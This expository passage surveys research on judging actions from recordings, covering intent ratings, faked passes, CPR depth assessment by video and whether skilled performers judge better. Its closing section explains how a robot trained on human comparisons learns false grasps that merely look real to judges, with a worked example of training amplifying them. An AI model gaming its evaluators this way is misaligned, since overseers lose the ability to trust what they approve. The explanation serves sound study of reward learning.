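Turner and colleagues suspected that viewers think less about a person they can hardly see. To test this, they filmed plainly deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup or kicking over a bin. Viewers rated how intentional the acts were, giving them 6.4 when filmed from outside but 5.0 when filmed by a chest camera that did not show the wearer's body. When the chest camera showed the arms or feet, the rating rose to 6.5. Showing viewers the wearer's photograph and name did not have this effect, so they apparently needed to see the limbs move.

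This experiment is unusually informative because the actors were known to have tipped over the cup on purpose, so the lower ratings were further from the truth. The team also used real police incidents, where a higher rating of intent may or may not have been fairer to the officer.

The effect could influence court cases. In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois considered a case in which an officer knocked on a car window and the startled driver crashed. Of those who saw the chest-camera film, 49 percent would have charged the officer with assault, compared with 71 percent of those who saw the dashboard film. However, their ratings of intent predicted these decisions only weakly, so other factors must have played a part.

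### Reading a feint or the purpose of a grasp

Intent does sometimes show in movement. The lifters who pretended that a box was heavier or lighter than it was could not hide its real weight, and observers could tell what they were pretending. People also reach for a bottle slightly differently depending on whether they are going to drink from it or pour, and Andrea Cavallo and colleagues found in 2016 that observers can use these differences to tell which the person intends before either happens.

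Sport provides a harder test because the performer is trying to mislead. *Deception Detection in Action* (Cañal-Bruland, 2017) describes research by Natalie Sebanz and Maggie Shiffrar on fake passes in basketball. Expert players spotted the fakes better than novices did in short video clips, but not in still pictures, which suggests that the useful evidence was in the movement. When shown only moving dots, the experts kept their advantage, while the novices did no better than chance. The dots must have contained some information about the fake because the experts could use it, so the novices failed because they could not interpret that information.

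Accuracy alone can be misleading because verdicts also depend on how willing a judge is to suspect a fake. Suppose a judge sees 50 fake passes and 50 real ones, and calls 30 of the fakes and 20 of the real passes "fake". That is 60 correct answers out of 100. After a warning that fakes are common, the judge may call 40 of the fakes and 30 of the real passes "fake". The judge now catches more fakes and accuses more honest passers, but still gets 60 right. Cañal-Bruland suspects that expectations and emotions mostly change how readily people suspect deception and leave their ability to see it much as it was. The referees who gave harsher cards when watching in slow motion, without becoming more accurate, may have shifted in a similar way.

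Whether a fake succeeds depends on what the performer has to imitate. The lifters could not imitate the lean that goes with a heavy box. A pass is easier to fake because the arms can start the same movement whether or not the ball will leave the hands. The fake only has to look like a real pass until the defender commits to a response. Someone who watches the whole recording has an advantage over the defender because they can see whether the ball went to the team-mate.

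A footballer who exaggerates a fall can also mislead someone watching the recording. After a light touch on the leg, he can use his own muscles to throw himself forward, producing much of the movement that a hard kick would have caused. Bingham's condition for reading forces from movement therefore fails. A replay may show exactly when contact occurred without making clear whether it brought him down.

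### What the performer already knows

A player who falls usually knows whether he meant to, but a referee has to infer it from video, and reaches different answers depending on the playback speed, the camera angle and perhaps the number of replays. People do not always know their own reasons, and a reflex may be over before they have formed a plan. But people can be wrong about how they perform a skill and still know what they are trying to do, as the ball catchers who wrongly described their gaze knew they were trying to catch the ball.

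An outsider cannot reliably find out what a performer intended, since no sensor records intention and the performer may have good reason to lie. Researchers get around this by assigning the intention in advance, such as by asking people to pretend that a box is heavy or to knock over a cup. A coach can do the same in training by telling players to fake some passes and make others, then checking whether a judge can tell them apart on film. In a real match or a criminal trial, nobody assigned the intention, so there is no record to check the verdict against.

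## Chest compressions judged from video and checked by a sensor

In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), a rescuer pushes down rhythmically on the breastbone of a person whose heart has stopped, which keeps some blood flowing to the brain. Trainees practise on manikins with sensors that measure each push. Researchers can film the practice, ask judges what they see, and compare the answers with the sensor readings.

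European guidelines recommend compressions 5 to 6 centimetres deep, at 100 to 120 a minute, with the hands on the lower half of the breastbone. The chest should come all the way back up after each push. The manikin used in *Relationship Between Body Mass Index and Chest Compression Quality* shows a separate green or red signal for depth, rate and release. *Assessing practical skills in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Sánchez González, Martínez and colleagues, 2017) cites a test in which a calibrated drill press pushed on a manikin similar to the one in that study, and the manikin's depth readings were off by less than 1 millimetre.

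Some emergency dispatchers can now watch a caller's CPR live through a phone camera and tell the caller to push faster or deeper, so a dispatcher's misjudgment can affect the patient.

### Rate and depth in the Pécs pilot

In *Feasibility of video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation when the lay responder is alone*, Bánfai, Betlehem and colleagues (2025) tested ten employees of the University of Pécs in Hungary. Each had to prop up a phone without help and then compress a manikin's chest for 30 seconds, once in a living room and once in a yard. Five CPR instructors, who averaged about ten years of teaching experience, watched each of the 20 recordings twice. They rated how easy each aspect was to assess, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good), and judged whether the participant had done it correctly.

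| Aspect | Ease of assessment (1–4) | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers interlocked | 3.6 | 86% |
| Rate | 3.6 | 84% |
| Place of the hands on the chest | 2.9 | 78% |
| Depth | 3.1 | 32% |

The instructors knew that depth was harder to assess than rate, but they still rated the ease of assessing depth slightly above 3, which means "good". They rated it at 3.8 and 3.6 for two of the videos, and all five instructors judged the depth in both wrongly. For another video, they rated the ease of assessing rate at 1.2, and all five judged the rate correctly.

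The published results appear to contain an error. The rows for videos 11 to 20 repeat those for videos 1 to 10 in a different order, matching to the decimal in all 12 columns. Separate judgments of ten different videos would not match so exactly. Someone may have copied one set of results over the other, or entered ten videos twice.

Removing the repeated rows leaves the percentages unchanged, with 16 of 50 judgments correct for depth and 42 of 50 for rate, but it means the table contains half as much evidence as it seems to. If the 50 judgments were independent, the margin of error for depth would be about 13 percentage points either way, but it is wider because the same five people made all of them. Even so, the difference between rate and depth is too large to dismiss. In nine of the ten distinct videos, more instructors were right about rate than about depth, and in the tenth the numbers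 were equal. Across the ten videos, ratings of how easy depth was to assess had a correlation of only 0.01 with the number of correct answers, so the instructors' confidence did not predict their accuracy.

The main article does not list the answers the instructors could choose from, so it is unclear how 32 percent compares with chance. *Impact of a short training on the recognition of excessively deep chest compressions* (Schulte, Klasen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test, whose form offered three answers for depth: too shallow, correct or too deep. With three answers, random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so the Pécs instructors would have done no better than chance, and with only two they would have done worse. The 84 percent for rate may overstate how well they could judge it. The dispatcher had told participants the target rate, and if most of them kept to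 it, an instructor who always answered "correct" would have scored well.

Dispatchers also trust video more for rate than for depth. In *Dispatcher Self-assessment and Attitude Toward Video Assistance as a New Tool* (Ecker, Wingen and colleagues, 2022), four experienced dispatchers guided volunteers through eight minutes of CPR by video. After 94 percent of the sessions, the dispatcher strongly agreed that the picture showed errors in rate, compared with 59 percent for depth. Yet only about a third of the volunteers had an average rate within the target. The dispatchers may have missed the wrong rates, or noticed them but failed to get the volunteers to change.

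Rate should be easier to judge than depth because anyone can count compressions, and a correct rate produces 17 to 20 in ten seconds. To judge depth, the viewer needs something of known size in the picture, because a centimetre of chest movement can take up any length on the screen. The estimate also has to be accurate to within one centimetre.

Judges still make mistakes about rate. In *Instructor Assessment of Adult CPR Skills*, 33 instructors watched six two-minute videos, and their assessments differed significantly from the manikin's readings on every skill, including rate. Sánchez González and colleagues also question an earlier study of children's CPR in which video reviewers judged rate well. The reviewers could see a breathing monitor, whose trace rises and falls with the compressions, and may have judged the rate from it.

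### Why another study found 89 percent accuracy for depth

Kang, Cha and colleagues (2014), in *Factors affecting the accuracy of chest compression depth estimation*, report an accuracy of 0.89, nearly three times the Pécs figure. They showed 25 clips to 103 doctors, nurses and emergency medical technicians, who estimated the depth of the compressions. Each clip showed compressions at a steady depth between 0 and 7 centimetres. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 5 centimetres as the true depth, so an estimate of 4 centimetres counted as correct even when the true depth was between 1 and 2.

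Kang and colleagues also scored the answers in two stricter ways, first against the European target of 5 to 6 centimetres and then by whether the viewer named the exact one-centimetre band.

| True depth | Clips | Right side of 5 cm | Scored against the 5–6 cm target | Exact band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 cm | 2 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 1–2 cm | 5 | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 2–3 cm | 6 | 99% | 100% | 41% |
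| 3–4 cm | 2 | 92% | 99% | 33% |
| 4–5 cm | 2 | 60% | 70% | 30% |
| 5–6 cm | 5 | 70% | 28% | 28% |
| 6–7 cm | 3 | 94% | 34% | 34% |
| All | 25 | 89% | 75% | 40% |

(It is unclear why the clips of 4 to 5 centimetres did better against the target than against the single limit.)

Seventeen of the clips showed compressions shallower than 5 centimetres, so a viewer could have scored 68 percent by answering "too shallow" every time. When the real depth was within the European target, viewers recognised this only 28 percent of the time.

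If Kang and colleagues had used only their ten clips of compressions 4 to 7 centimetres deep, accuracy against the European target would have been 38 percent. That is close to the 32 percent from Pécs, where participants were trying to press 5 to 6 centimetres deep and presumably often came near that depth. The two studies' results are therefore more similar than their overall accuracy figures imply. People can see that a compression is far too shallow, but they can't tell whether it is off by a centimetre.

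### Camera position and picture quality

In *Visual assessment of CPR quality during pediatric cardiac arrest* (*Resuscitation*, 2015), 125 pediatric healthcare providers watched 12 videos of good and poor CPR on a manikin. They were right 65.6 percent of the time overall, with 70.8 percent from the side of the bed, 68.8 percent from the foot and 57.2 percent from the head. The side was the best position for judging compression depth, but position made no significant difference for judging rate.

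Kang and colleagues also found that accuracy was lowest from the head of the bed, at 77 percent, compared with 96 percent from either the side or the foot. But in the Pécs study, the instructors still judged depth badly even though most participants put the phone on the ground about a metre away, with the victim side-on. From there, the chest moves up and down across the picture, so a flat image should preserve the movement.

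A sharper picture may not help much either. In *Impact of video quality when evaluating video-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Plata, Nellessen and colleagues (2021) showed seven clips to 46 paramedics and 47 emergency physicians. One clip showed correct CPR, and each of the others contained one mistake. Viewers classified 77.3 percent correctly at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 76.8 percent at 320 by 240, and 71.5 percent at 128 by 96. The differences were not significant, but the researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 25 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

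The exception was the clip with compressions more than 7 centimetres deep. Viewers recognised the mistake 42.9 percent of the time in the sharpest version, 50 percent in the middle one and 13.8 percent in the poorest. If the picture covered 1.5 metres from top to bottom, one pixel in the poorest version would cover 1.6 centimetres, about the difference between a correct compression of 5.5 centimetres and one of 7. In the sharpest version, that difference would take up about 11 pixels, which should be enough to see. Viewers of that version still missed the mistake more than half the time, so they apparently failed to use information that was in the recording.

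### Incomplete release mistaken for shallow depth

Two different mistakes can produce the same visible movement. If a rescuer pushes the chest down 5.5 centimetres but keeps leaning on it, the chest may rise only to 2 centimetres below its resting height, so it moves 3.5 centimetres with each push. It moves the same distance when a rescuer releases fully but pushes down only 3.5 centimetres.

Wetzel, Wienstroer and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of professional background on assessment of simulated cardiopulmonary resuscitation videos*, say this shorter movement is probably why paramedics and emergency physicians often mistook incomplete release for shallow compressions. In the test by Schulte and colleagues, viewers judged the compressions too shallow in about a quarter of the clips that showed incomplete release. They mistook shallow compressions for incomplete release in about 13 percent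 of the shallow clips.

The confusion matters because the two mistakes need different corrections. A rescuer who is leaning on the chest needs to let it rise, and telling them to push harder could make the compressions too deep. To distinguish the mistakes, a judge has to know how high the chest is at rest. A clip may not show this unless it starts before the first compression.

### Four minutes of training

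If the information is in the recording, instruction might help judges use it. Schulte and colleagues randomly assigned 88 paramedics and emergency physicians to two groups. One group first watched a four-minute presentation comparing correct compressions with ones that were too deep. Both groups then judged 42 ten-second clips, each containing at most one mistake. The table shows the percentage of clips each group classified correctly.

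| What the clip showed | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Too deep | 59.2% | 87.9% |
| Too shallow | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Incomplete release | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Too slow | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| Too fast | 81.7% | 88.2% |
| Hands in the wrong place | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Correct CPR | 55.7% | 58.2% |

Only the improvement for deep compressions was statistically significant. The rates were also easy to tell apart, since the slow clips ran at 80 compressions a minute and the fast ones at 140. Rates of 95 or 125 would have been harder to judge.

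Trained viewers may have learned to see depth better, or only become more willing to call a compression too deep. They also gave that answer for 6.8 percent of the correct clips, compared with 1.5 percent for untrained viewers. A measure called d′ estimates how well viewers could tell deep clips from correct ones, separately from their willingness to answer "too deep". It was about 2.4 for the untrained group and 2.7 for the trained group, a small difference. There were too few false alarms to be sure, but these figures suggest that people could already see much of the difference in depth and mainly learned how deep counts as too deep.

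The poor results for correct CPR are partly a product of the scoring. A viewer only had to tick the right answer in one category to identify a mistake, but had to get all four categories right to identify correct CPR. If someone is right 87 percent of the time in each category, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four right is

0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.57

Both groups scored about that. Viewers may also have expected a mistake, since six of every seven clips contained one. In the study by Plata and colleagues, viewers wrongly found fault with correct CPR 41.3 percent of the time. A dispatcher who makes the same error may make the compressions worse.

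People do not seem to learn this standard reliably from professional experience. Wetzel and colleagues found no link between the accuracy of 61 viewers and their profession, years of work or number of CPR courses. Kang and colleagues found no benefit from having taken part in more resuscitations. The study of viewpoints did find such a benefit, and it also found better results among people who had recently taken a course. Schulte and colleagues tested their participants immediately after the training, so it is unknown how long the improvement lasts.

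### Do rescuers know their own depth?

Instructors can misjudge compressions even when they watch in person. Sánchez González and colleagues had three experienced instructors watch 54 medical transport workers perform compressions on a manikin. The instructors scored depth, rate, release and hand position from 0 to 100. Their overall scores were close to the manikin's on average, but could differ by about 50 points in either direction for an individual worker.

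Part of that disagreement may come from the manikin's depth score, which is the percentage of compressions within the target. Someone who always presses to 4.9 centimetres therefore scores 0, and someone who always presses to 5.1 scores 100, although nobody could be expected to see the difference.

Rescuers can feel their own compressions, but they feel force most directly, and the target is a depth. A stiff chest sinks less than a soft one under the same push, so even a rescuer with a good sense of force cannot tell from it how deep a compression went. Rescuers also see their hands from above, which is a poor angle for judging how far they move.

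Cheng, Overly and colleagues (2015), in *Perception of CPR quality*, compared 324 healthcare providers' estimates of CPR quality in a simulated cardiac arrest with the measured quality. The researchers gave one group a short CPR training session just beforehand, a second group a display with live feedback on the compressions, a third group both, and a fourth group neither. All four groups overestimated how often the compressions were deep enough, by 16 to 61 percentage points on average, and how often the rate was right, by 0.2 to 51 points.

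*Perception of CPR quality* reports that between 0 and 13 percent of participants, depending on the group, estimated compression depth accurately, compared with 5 to 46 percent for rate. When there was a feedback display, 27.8 percent of the people doing compressions were accurate about depth, compared with 7.4 percent of the team leaders. The performers' advantage may have come from the display rather than from touch.

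These figures aren't directly comparable with the results from Pécs, because Cheng and colleagues asked people to estimate quality over a whole resuscitation, while the Pécs instructors judged 30-second clips. But in both studies, depth was harder to judge than rate, whether people were watching someone else or taking part themselves.

A further experiment suggests that getting better at compressions does not necessarily make people better at judging those of others. In *Simulation Intervention With Manikin-Based Objective Metrics Improves CPR Instructor Chest Compression Performance* (Al-Rasheed, Devine and colleagues, 2013), 30 instructors and course coordinators performed compressions for two minutes, judged six videos, and later did both again. Those who received live feedback from the manikin in the second round performed better compressions but did not become better judges.

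None of this establishes an inverted gap, because people also find it hard to produce the right depth. According to a review by ILCOR, the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, all 30 instructors in that experiment performed compressions below the required standard at the start. *Validating peer-led assessments of CPR performance* provides some evidence on the other side. The median depth was within the target for two of the three groups tested and slightly too deep for the third, though a median within the target doesn't show how many individuals achieved it.

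A direct test would have the same people press 5 to 6 centimetres deep without feedback, then judge clips covering a similar range of depths. If they hit the target in 70 percent of their own attempts but judged only 35 percent of the clips correctly, that would be good evidence of an inverted gap.

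## Whether performers make better judges

The CPR instructors whose compressions improved with feedback did not become better at judging compressions on video. In sport, though, skilled players often judge recordings better than other people, and psychologists disagree about why.

The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposed that people perceive actions with the same mental representations they use to produce them, a theory called *common coding*. According to *How to Trick Your Opponent*, watching a movement makes people readier to perform it, and being able to perform a movement makes them more sensitive to it in others. On this theory, a basketball player who sees a shooter's wrist bend draws on how her own wrist moved in thousands of shots and where the ball went.

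The rival explanation is visual experience. People who have watched thousands of shots learn where to look and which details matter, whether or not they can shoot. Most skilled players have both played and watched a lot, so their success rarely favours either explanation. In Sebanz and Shiffrar's research, the players who recognised fake passes from moving dots could have learned to do so by playing or by watching. Better evidence comes from people who have mostly watched, and from people who have practised a movement without seeing it.

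### Free throws judged by players, coaches and journalists

*Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten Italian professional players with five coaches, five sports journalists and ten students who had never played. The players trained for about 7 hours a week, and the coaches and journalists watched basketball for about 8. Everyone saw films of 12 free throws by one professional, six of which went in. The films stopped at one of ten points between 0.43 and 1.62 seconds, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds, so viewers of the shorter clips had only his body to judge from.

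| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct when they made a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Students | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

These averages include the longest clips, in which the ball had almost reached the basket and nearly everyone was right. The students tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight. The coaches and journalists answered earlier, about as readily as the players, but were wrong much more often. The players' correct answers began to outnumber their "I don't know" answers after 0.57 seconds, about a fifth of a second before the ball left the hand. For the coaches and journalists this happened after 0.71 seconds, and for the students after 0.78.

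The films contained clues that the coaches and journalists apparently failed to use. Aglioti and colleagues measured the shooter's joints and found that in missed shots his knees straightened earlier and his wrist extended less just before release. At the moment of release, only the angle of his little finger differed.

In a second experiment, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured the response in a muscle of the little finger. A larger response means the brain is readier to move that muscle. When a clip ended at the moment of release, the players' response was larger for misses than for successful shots. The other groups showed no such difference. This fits common coding, since the players' brains responded to the detail that mattered by readying the part of the body that would have controlled it. The experiment doesn't show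 that this response helped them predict the shots. Participants gave no answers during the test because pressing a key would have disturbed the measurement.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate playing from watching. The coaches were former players who had stopped about nine years earlier on average, so half of the "watchers" once had the skill themselves. Players also see shots from the court while journalists see them from the stands, so they may learn different things from the same hours of watching. Each viewer saw the same 12 shots at ten different lengths, in random order. Someone who recognised the start of a shot from a longer clip could have remembered how it ended, and players may be better at telling one shot from another.

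*The influence of expertise on brain activation of the action observation network* points out another problem with comparisons to complete novices, who may do badly because the whole task is unfamiliar to them, including making decisions under time pressure. The study therefore compared tennis experts with volleyball experts as they watched serves from both sports.

### Rugby kickers and their team-mates

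Rugby allows a neater comparison, because usually only one or two players on a team take the kicks at goal and the rest watch. In *Kicking in or kicking out?*, Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023) analysed predictions by 35 people who had played as kickers, 26 who had played in other positions and 64 who had never played rugby. The participants watched 144 clips of kicks by four players, filmed from behind, from the side or with only the ball and foot in view. Each clip stopped a fifth of a second after the foot met the ball.

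Paolini and colleagues scored the answers with d′, the measure of how well a viewer tells two kinds of clip apart. For a viewer who has no preference for either answer and sees equal numbers of both, it converts to accuracy as

share correct = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The kickers' average d′ of 0.19 is equivalent to about 54 percent correct. The other players scored −0.005, or 50 percent, and the people who had never played scored −0.16, or 47 percent. So even the kickers did little better than someone tossing a coin.

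The paper's summary describes the kickers as better overall than both other groups, but their advantage over their team-mates was statistically significant only in the view from behind. Among the 52 players who had given enough detail, those who had taken more kicks predicted better in that view, while the number of matches they had watched made no apparent difference. This supports common coding only weakly, because the researchers chose the view from behind after the kickers had already done well there, and the statistical model as a whole fell just short of significance. Participants also reported their experience in an online questionnaire, and the researchers removed nine people whose answers made no sense, including one who reported taking more than 1,000 kicks but never playing rugby.

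### Changing what people can do

Experiments that change a person's motor experience are more convincing than comparisons of people who already differ. Antonino Casile and Martin Giese taught blindfolded people an unusual gait, in which the arms and legs move out of their normal rhythm. Afterwards the learners were better at distinguishing that gait by sight. They had not watched themselves practise, so visual experience can't easily explain the improvement.

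Moving while judging may also help. In *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction*, participants watched clips of free throws that stopped early and predicted whether each shot would go in, fall short or go long. They either just watched or bent their right wrist while watching, imitating the shooter or moving as fast as they could. Imitating the shooter improved the predictions of less skilled players.

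A person's own movement can also interfere with their judgment. Antonia Hamilton, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith showed in 2004 that lifting a box systematically biases how heavy another person's box looks. This is good evidence that performing and perceiving interact. But a bias is an error, so the finding gives no reason to think that being able to lift makes people better judges of weight.

Ikegami and Ganesh (2017), in *Shared Mechanisms in the Estimation of Self-Generated Actions*, tested how well expert darts players could judge where darts landed. The players threw at the centre of a board in a room that went dark as each dart left the hand, then marked where they thought it had landed. An experimenter measured where it really was. Between rounds, the players watched films of a novice whose darts disappeared from view after release, and guessed which of 11 zones each dart had hit.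 Random guesses would be right 9 percent of the time.

The experts who heard the correct answer after each guess got better at predicting the novice's throws, but their own darts drifted further from the centre as the session went on. Their estimates of where their darts had landed did not change, so they were evidently unaware of the drift. Learning to predict a novice bowler's results did not make their throws worse. Watching a novice dart thrower also had no such effect when the researchers kept the experts' predictions from improving, which they did by withholding the answers and misleading the experts about what the novice was aiming at.

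Ikegami and Ganesh explain this with a *forward model*, a brain circuit that predicts the outcome of one's own movements. If experts use part of the same circuit to predict other people's throws, adjusting it to fit a novice will make it less accurate for their own. The explanation depends partly on a mathematical model of the results, but the results are hard to explain if judging relies on a separate visual skill. They also mean that improving people's judgment can worsen their performance, at least temporarily.

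### Evidence that viewers do not need the skill

In 2014, Qin Zhu and Geoffrey Bingham, who had earlier run the experiments with barbell curls, tested common coding by asking viewers to watch point-light displays of people throwing and judge which target the thrower was aiming at. In one experiment, they tested whether it mattered who the thrower was, since people should read their own throws best if they perceive through their own motor system. In another, they tested whether the viewer's expertise in throwing mattered. In a third, they varied the thrower's sex and style of throwing, because if common coding is right, viewers should do best with a style that resembles their own.

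Overall, the results did not support these predictions. Everyone judged the target quite well. Zhu and Bingham concluded that people don't need motor experience to perceive an action, because the visible movement alone can provide enough information. Runeson and Frykholm had proposed the same principle for lifted weights.

Their conclusion is about what viewers need, so it leaves open whether skill helps on harder tasks. Almost everyone has thrown something, so even an unskilled thrower has some experience to draw on. Experts also have less room to do better when everyone does well. Throws at different targets probably differ throughout the body, whereas a free throw that just misses may differ from a good one by a few degrees at the wrist. It seems plausible that anyone can see large differences in movement and that practice helps people see small ones, but the experiments used different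 tasks and can't confirm this.

*Kinematic cues in perceptual weight judgement and their origins in box lifting* (Hamilton, Joyce and colleagues, 2005) provides more detailed evidence against a strong form of common coding. The researchers first had ten people lift identical-looking boxes of 50 to 850 grams without knowing the weight. They timed the grasp, when the hand is on the box but not yet moving, then the lift and the placing of the box on a shelf. On average, the duration of the grasp accounted for 34 percent of the variation in weight, the lift for 19 percent and the placing for 8 percent. Someone who judged weight from their own experience of lifting should therefore pay most attention to the grasp.

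Viewers relied more on the lift than on the grasp when judging the weight of a box. Hamilton and colleagues altered films of a hand lifting a box so that each phase lasted longer or shorter, and asked people to judge the weight. Halving the duration of the movement after the grasp, or extending it by half, changed the estimates more than cutting the grasp to a tenth of its duration or stretching it to five times. A further experiment showed that the lift caused this and that the placing had almost no effect.

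The film may be part of the problem. The normal grasp lasted 176 milliseconds, or four to five frames at the 25 frames a second that viewers saw, and people in preliminary tests did not notice small changes to it. A person lifting the box feels the load build up during the grasp, while a viewer just sees the hand stay still briefly. Viewers may know what a long grasp means but be unable to see when a grasp is long.

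Researchers have not settled whether playing or watching does more to improve judgment, and there appears to be no meta-analysis that separates their effects on accuracy. *Brain network of athletes in motor imagery and action anticipation*, published in 2025, pools brain scans of athletes and notes that experts consistently outperform novices, which supporters of both theories already accept. The experiments with blindfolded walkers and darts players strongly suggest that motor experience plays some part, but Zhu and Bingham's results suggest just as strongly that a judge need not be a performer.

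### Skill cannot add what the recording lacks

Where skill improves judgment, the best performers will tend to be the best judges, but they may still judge less well than they perform. In a preliminary test for *The inhibition of motor contagion induced by action observation*, six skilled hammer throwers watched clips that stopped as the hammer left the thrower's hands. They predicted whether it would land to the left, in the centre or to the right, so guessing would be right a third of the time. They were right 87 percent of the time for one throwing technique and 49 percent for another. The viewers and their skill were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what they watched.

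A judge's accuracy is r_a = G × R_e × R_s. Practice at playing or watching can teach a judge which cues matter (G) and make the judge more consistent (R_s), but it can't make the recording more informative (R_e). If R_e is 0.6, a novice with a G of 0.5 and an R_s of 0.8 reaches an accuracy of 0.24, and an expert with 0.9 for both reaches 0.49.

Performers aren't limited to what a recording shows, because they can feel the ball or the box. An inverted gap could therefore grow with practice, as a person's performance keeps improving after their judgment has improved as much as the recording allows. A coach's best player may judge footage better than a journalist would, but only for faults that the footage shows.

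Most of these experiments also hide the outcome, because anyone who sees the whole film of a free throw knows whether it went in. The advantage of playing experience matters most when the result never becomes visible, as with the force of a grip, but few of the studies have tested such cases.

### Testing the same people at both

No published study appears to have measured how well people perform a physical skill and how well the same people sort recordings of it, using the same scale and an instrument to check both. Without such a study, nobody can say how much better people are at performing any physical skill than at judging it, or in many cases whether they are better at all.

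Some experiments come close to testing whether performers make better judges. The CPR instructors both performed compressions and judged videos, but they judged only six videos. The darts experts threw darts, estimated where their own throws had landed and predicted where someone else's would land, and the researchers knew where every dart landed. However, the researchers measured the experts' throws in distance and their predictions in zones, and the films showed novices.

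Another experiment paired eight skilled basketball players with eight equally skilled observers. Each shooter took 150 shots from five distances, and goggles blocked both people's view as the ball left the hand. Both then judged whether the shot had gone in. The shooters, but not the observers, were biased towards answering "in" at the free-throw line. Performers who review film of themselves may have a similar bias, but the participants in this experiment judged live shots.

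Other studies test what performers can tell from the act itself. In *The role of visual feedback in metacognitive judgments of motor performance*, 60 basketball players predicted the results of their own free throws after losing sight of the ball at release or up to 0.8 seconds later. *Can Stephen Curry really know?* describes a similar test with a virtual throwing game, in which players had 2.5 seconds to predict a hit or a miss. Researchers can reliably check each prediction against the result of the throw, and could extend either design by filming the throws and showing them to the same players later.

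Darts may be the easiest skill to use, because throwing error and judging error can both be measured in centimetres. An expert's throwing error is the distance between the target and the dart, and the judging error is the distance between the dart and where the expert thinks it landed. The films would have to show throws at many different targets, without revealing which one the thrower was aiming at. If every throw were aimed at the centre and landed 3 centimetres away on average, a viewer could match that accuracy by marking the centre each time without watching the films. With varied targets, experts who land their own darts within 3 centimetres of the target on average but misplace filmed ones by 6 would show a clear inverted gap.

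## What a robot learns when its judge cannot see the difference

A coach or examiner who misjudges a recording usually affects one performer, but a robot trained on such judgments learns to repeat whatever the judge approved. Attempts that only look successful can grow from one in ten at the start of training to most of the robot's attempts.

### How comparisons become a reward

The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained on people's comparisons of 1 to 2 second clips gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total, R, is the sum of these numbers. The method assumes that the chance of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

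P = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

The system adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For example, if people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, the best fit gives A a total reward 1 higher than B's.

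People also press the wrong button now and then, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers will happen to favour A, so the formula becomes

P = 0.9 × exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) + 0.05

| R_A − R_B | Chance of choosing A, no random answers | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
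| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 71% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 95% |

Without this allowance, the system would assign a probability of 1 in 3,000 to a wrong answer about two clips whose totals differ by 8. A few such answers would force it to shrink the difference to make them less improbable. With the allowance, the probability of a wrong answer is 5 percent, however large the difference.

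### Careless slips and shared illusions

Random errors mostly slow learning. Christiano and colleagues measured this effect on their simulated robot tasks by replacing the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human answer ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful. On one task people did better than the program, apparently because their instructions told them to prefer a robot standing upright. So when people can see what matters, their random errors at most roughly double the number of comparisons needed.

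Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct an illusion that the judges share. Suppose clip A shows a real grasp and clip B shows the trick OpenAI described, in which the hand is only in front of the object. A judge who can see the difference but sometimes slips will choose A about 95 percent of the time. Judges who can't see it will choose A about half the time, and the best fit will give both clips the same total. The share choosing A will usually be within 10 percentage points of half after 100 comparisons and within one point after 10,000, so the extra answers reinforce the system's mistake of scoring a false grasp as highly as a real one.

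The false grasp may even look better than the real one. If 70 percent of judges prefer it, the formula gives it a total about 0.96 higher, and more answers from judges only make that figure more precise.

The "can't tell" button does not help when judges think they have seen two grasps, because they will press "tie" instead. The system counts a tie as half a vote for each clip, so it learns that the two are equally good.

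The way the system chooses which clips to show people may also make the illusion harder to discover. For the robot tasks, it trained three reward models on different random samples of people's answers and averaged their predictions. It showed people the pairs of clips for which the three predictions differed most. If the same illusion affected the answers used to train all three models, their predictions about false grasps will probably be similar, so the system will be less likely to show people those grasps again.

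Asking people about new clips throughout training catches some faults. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, a program learning the video game *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies. People can mark down such a rally when they see it, but they will keep approving false grasps filmed from the same camera.

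In the simulated robot tasks, the reward model used the robot's observations and actions, while the person watched a video. If the grasping robot learned in the same way, its reward model may have had enough information to tell real grasps from false ones. But the judges' answers would not have taught it to use that information.

### How training multiplies a false grasp

Many training methods now penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use a standard result about where such training ends up if it works perfectly:

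new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 100 percent. β is the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the policy change more.

Here is an example with invented numbers. An untrained robot makes a true grasp in 1 percent of attempts and a false grasp in 10 percent, and fails visibly in the other 89 percent. The judge can't tell true grasps from false ones, so both get a reward of 1, while visible failures get 0. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the weight of both kinds of grasp by exp(4), or about 55. The last column shows what happens if a better view cuts the false grasp's reward to 0.2.

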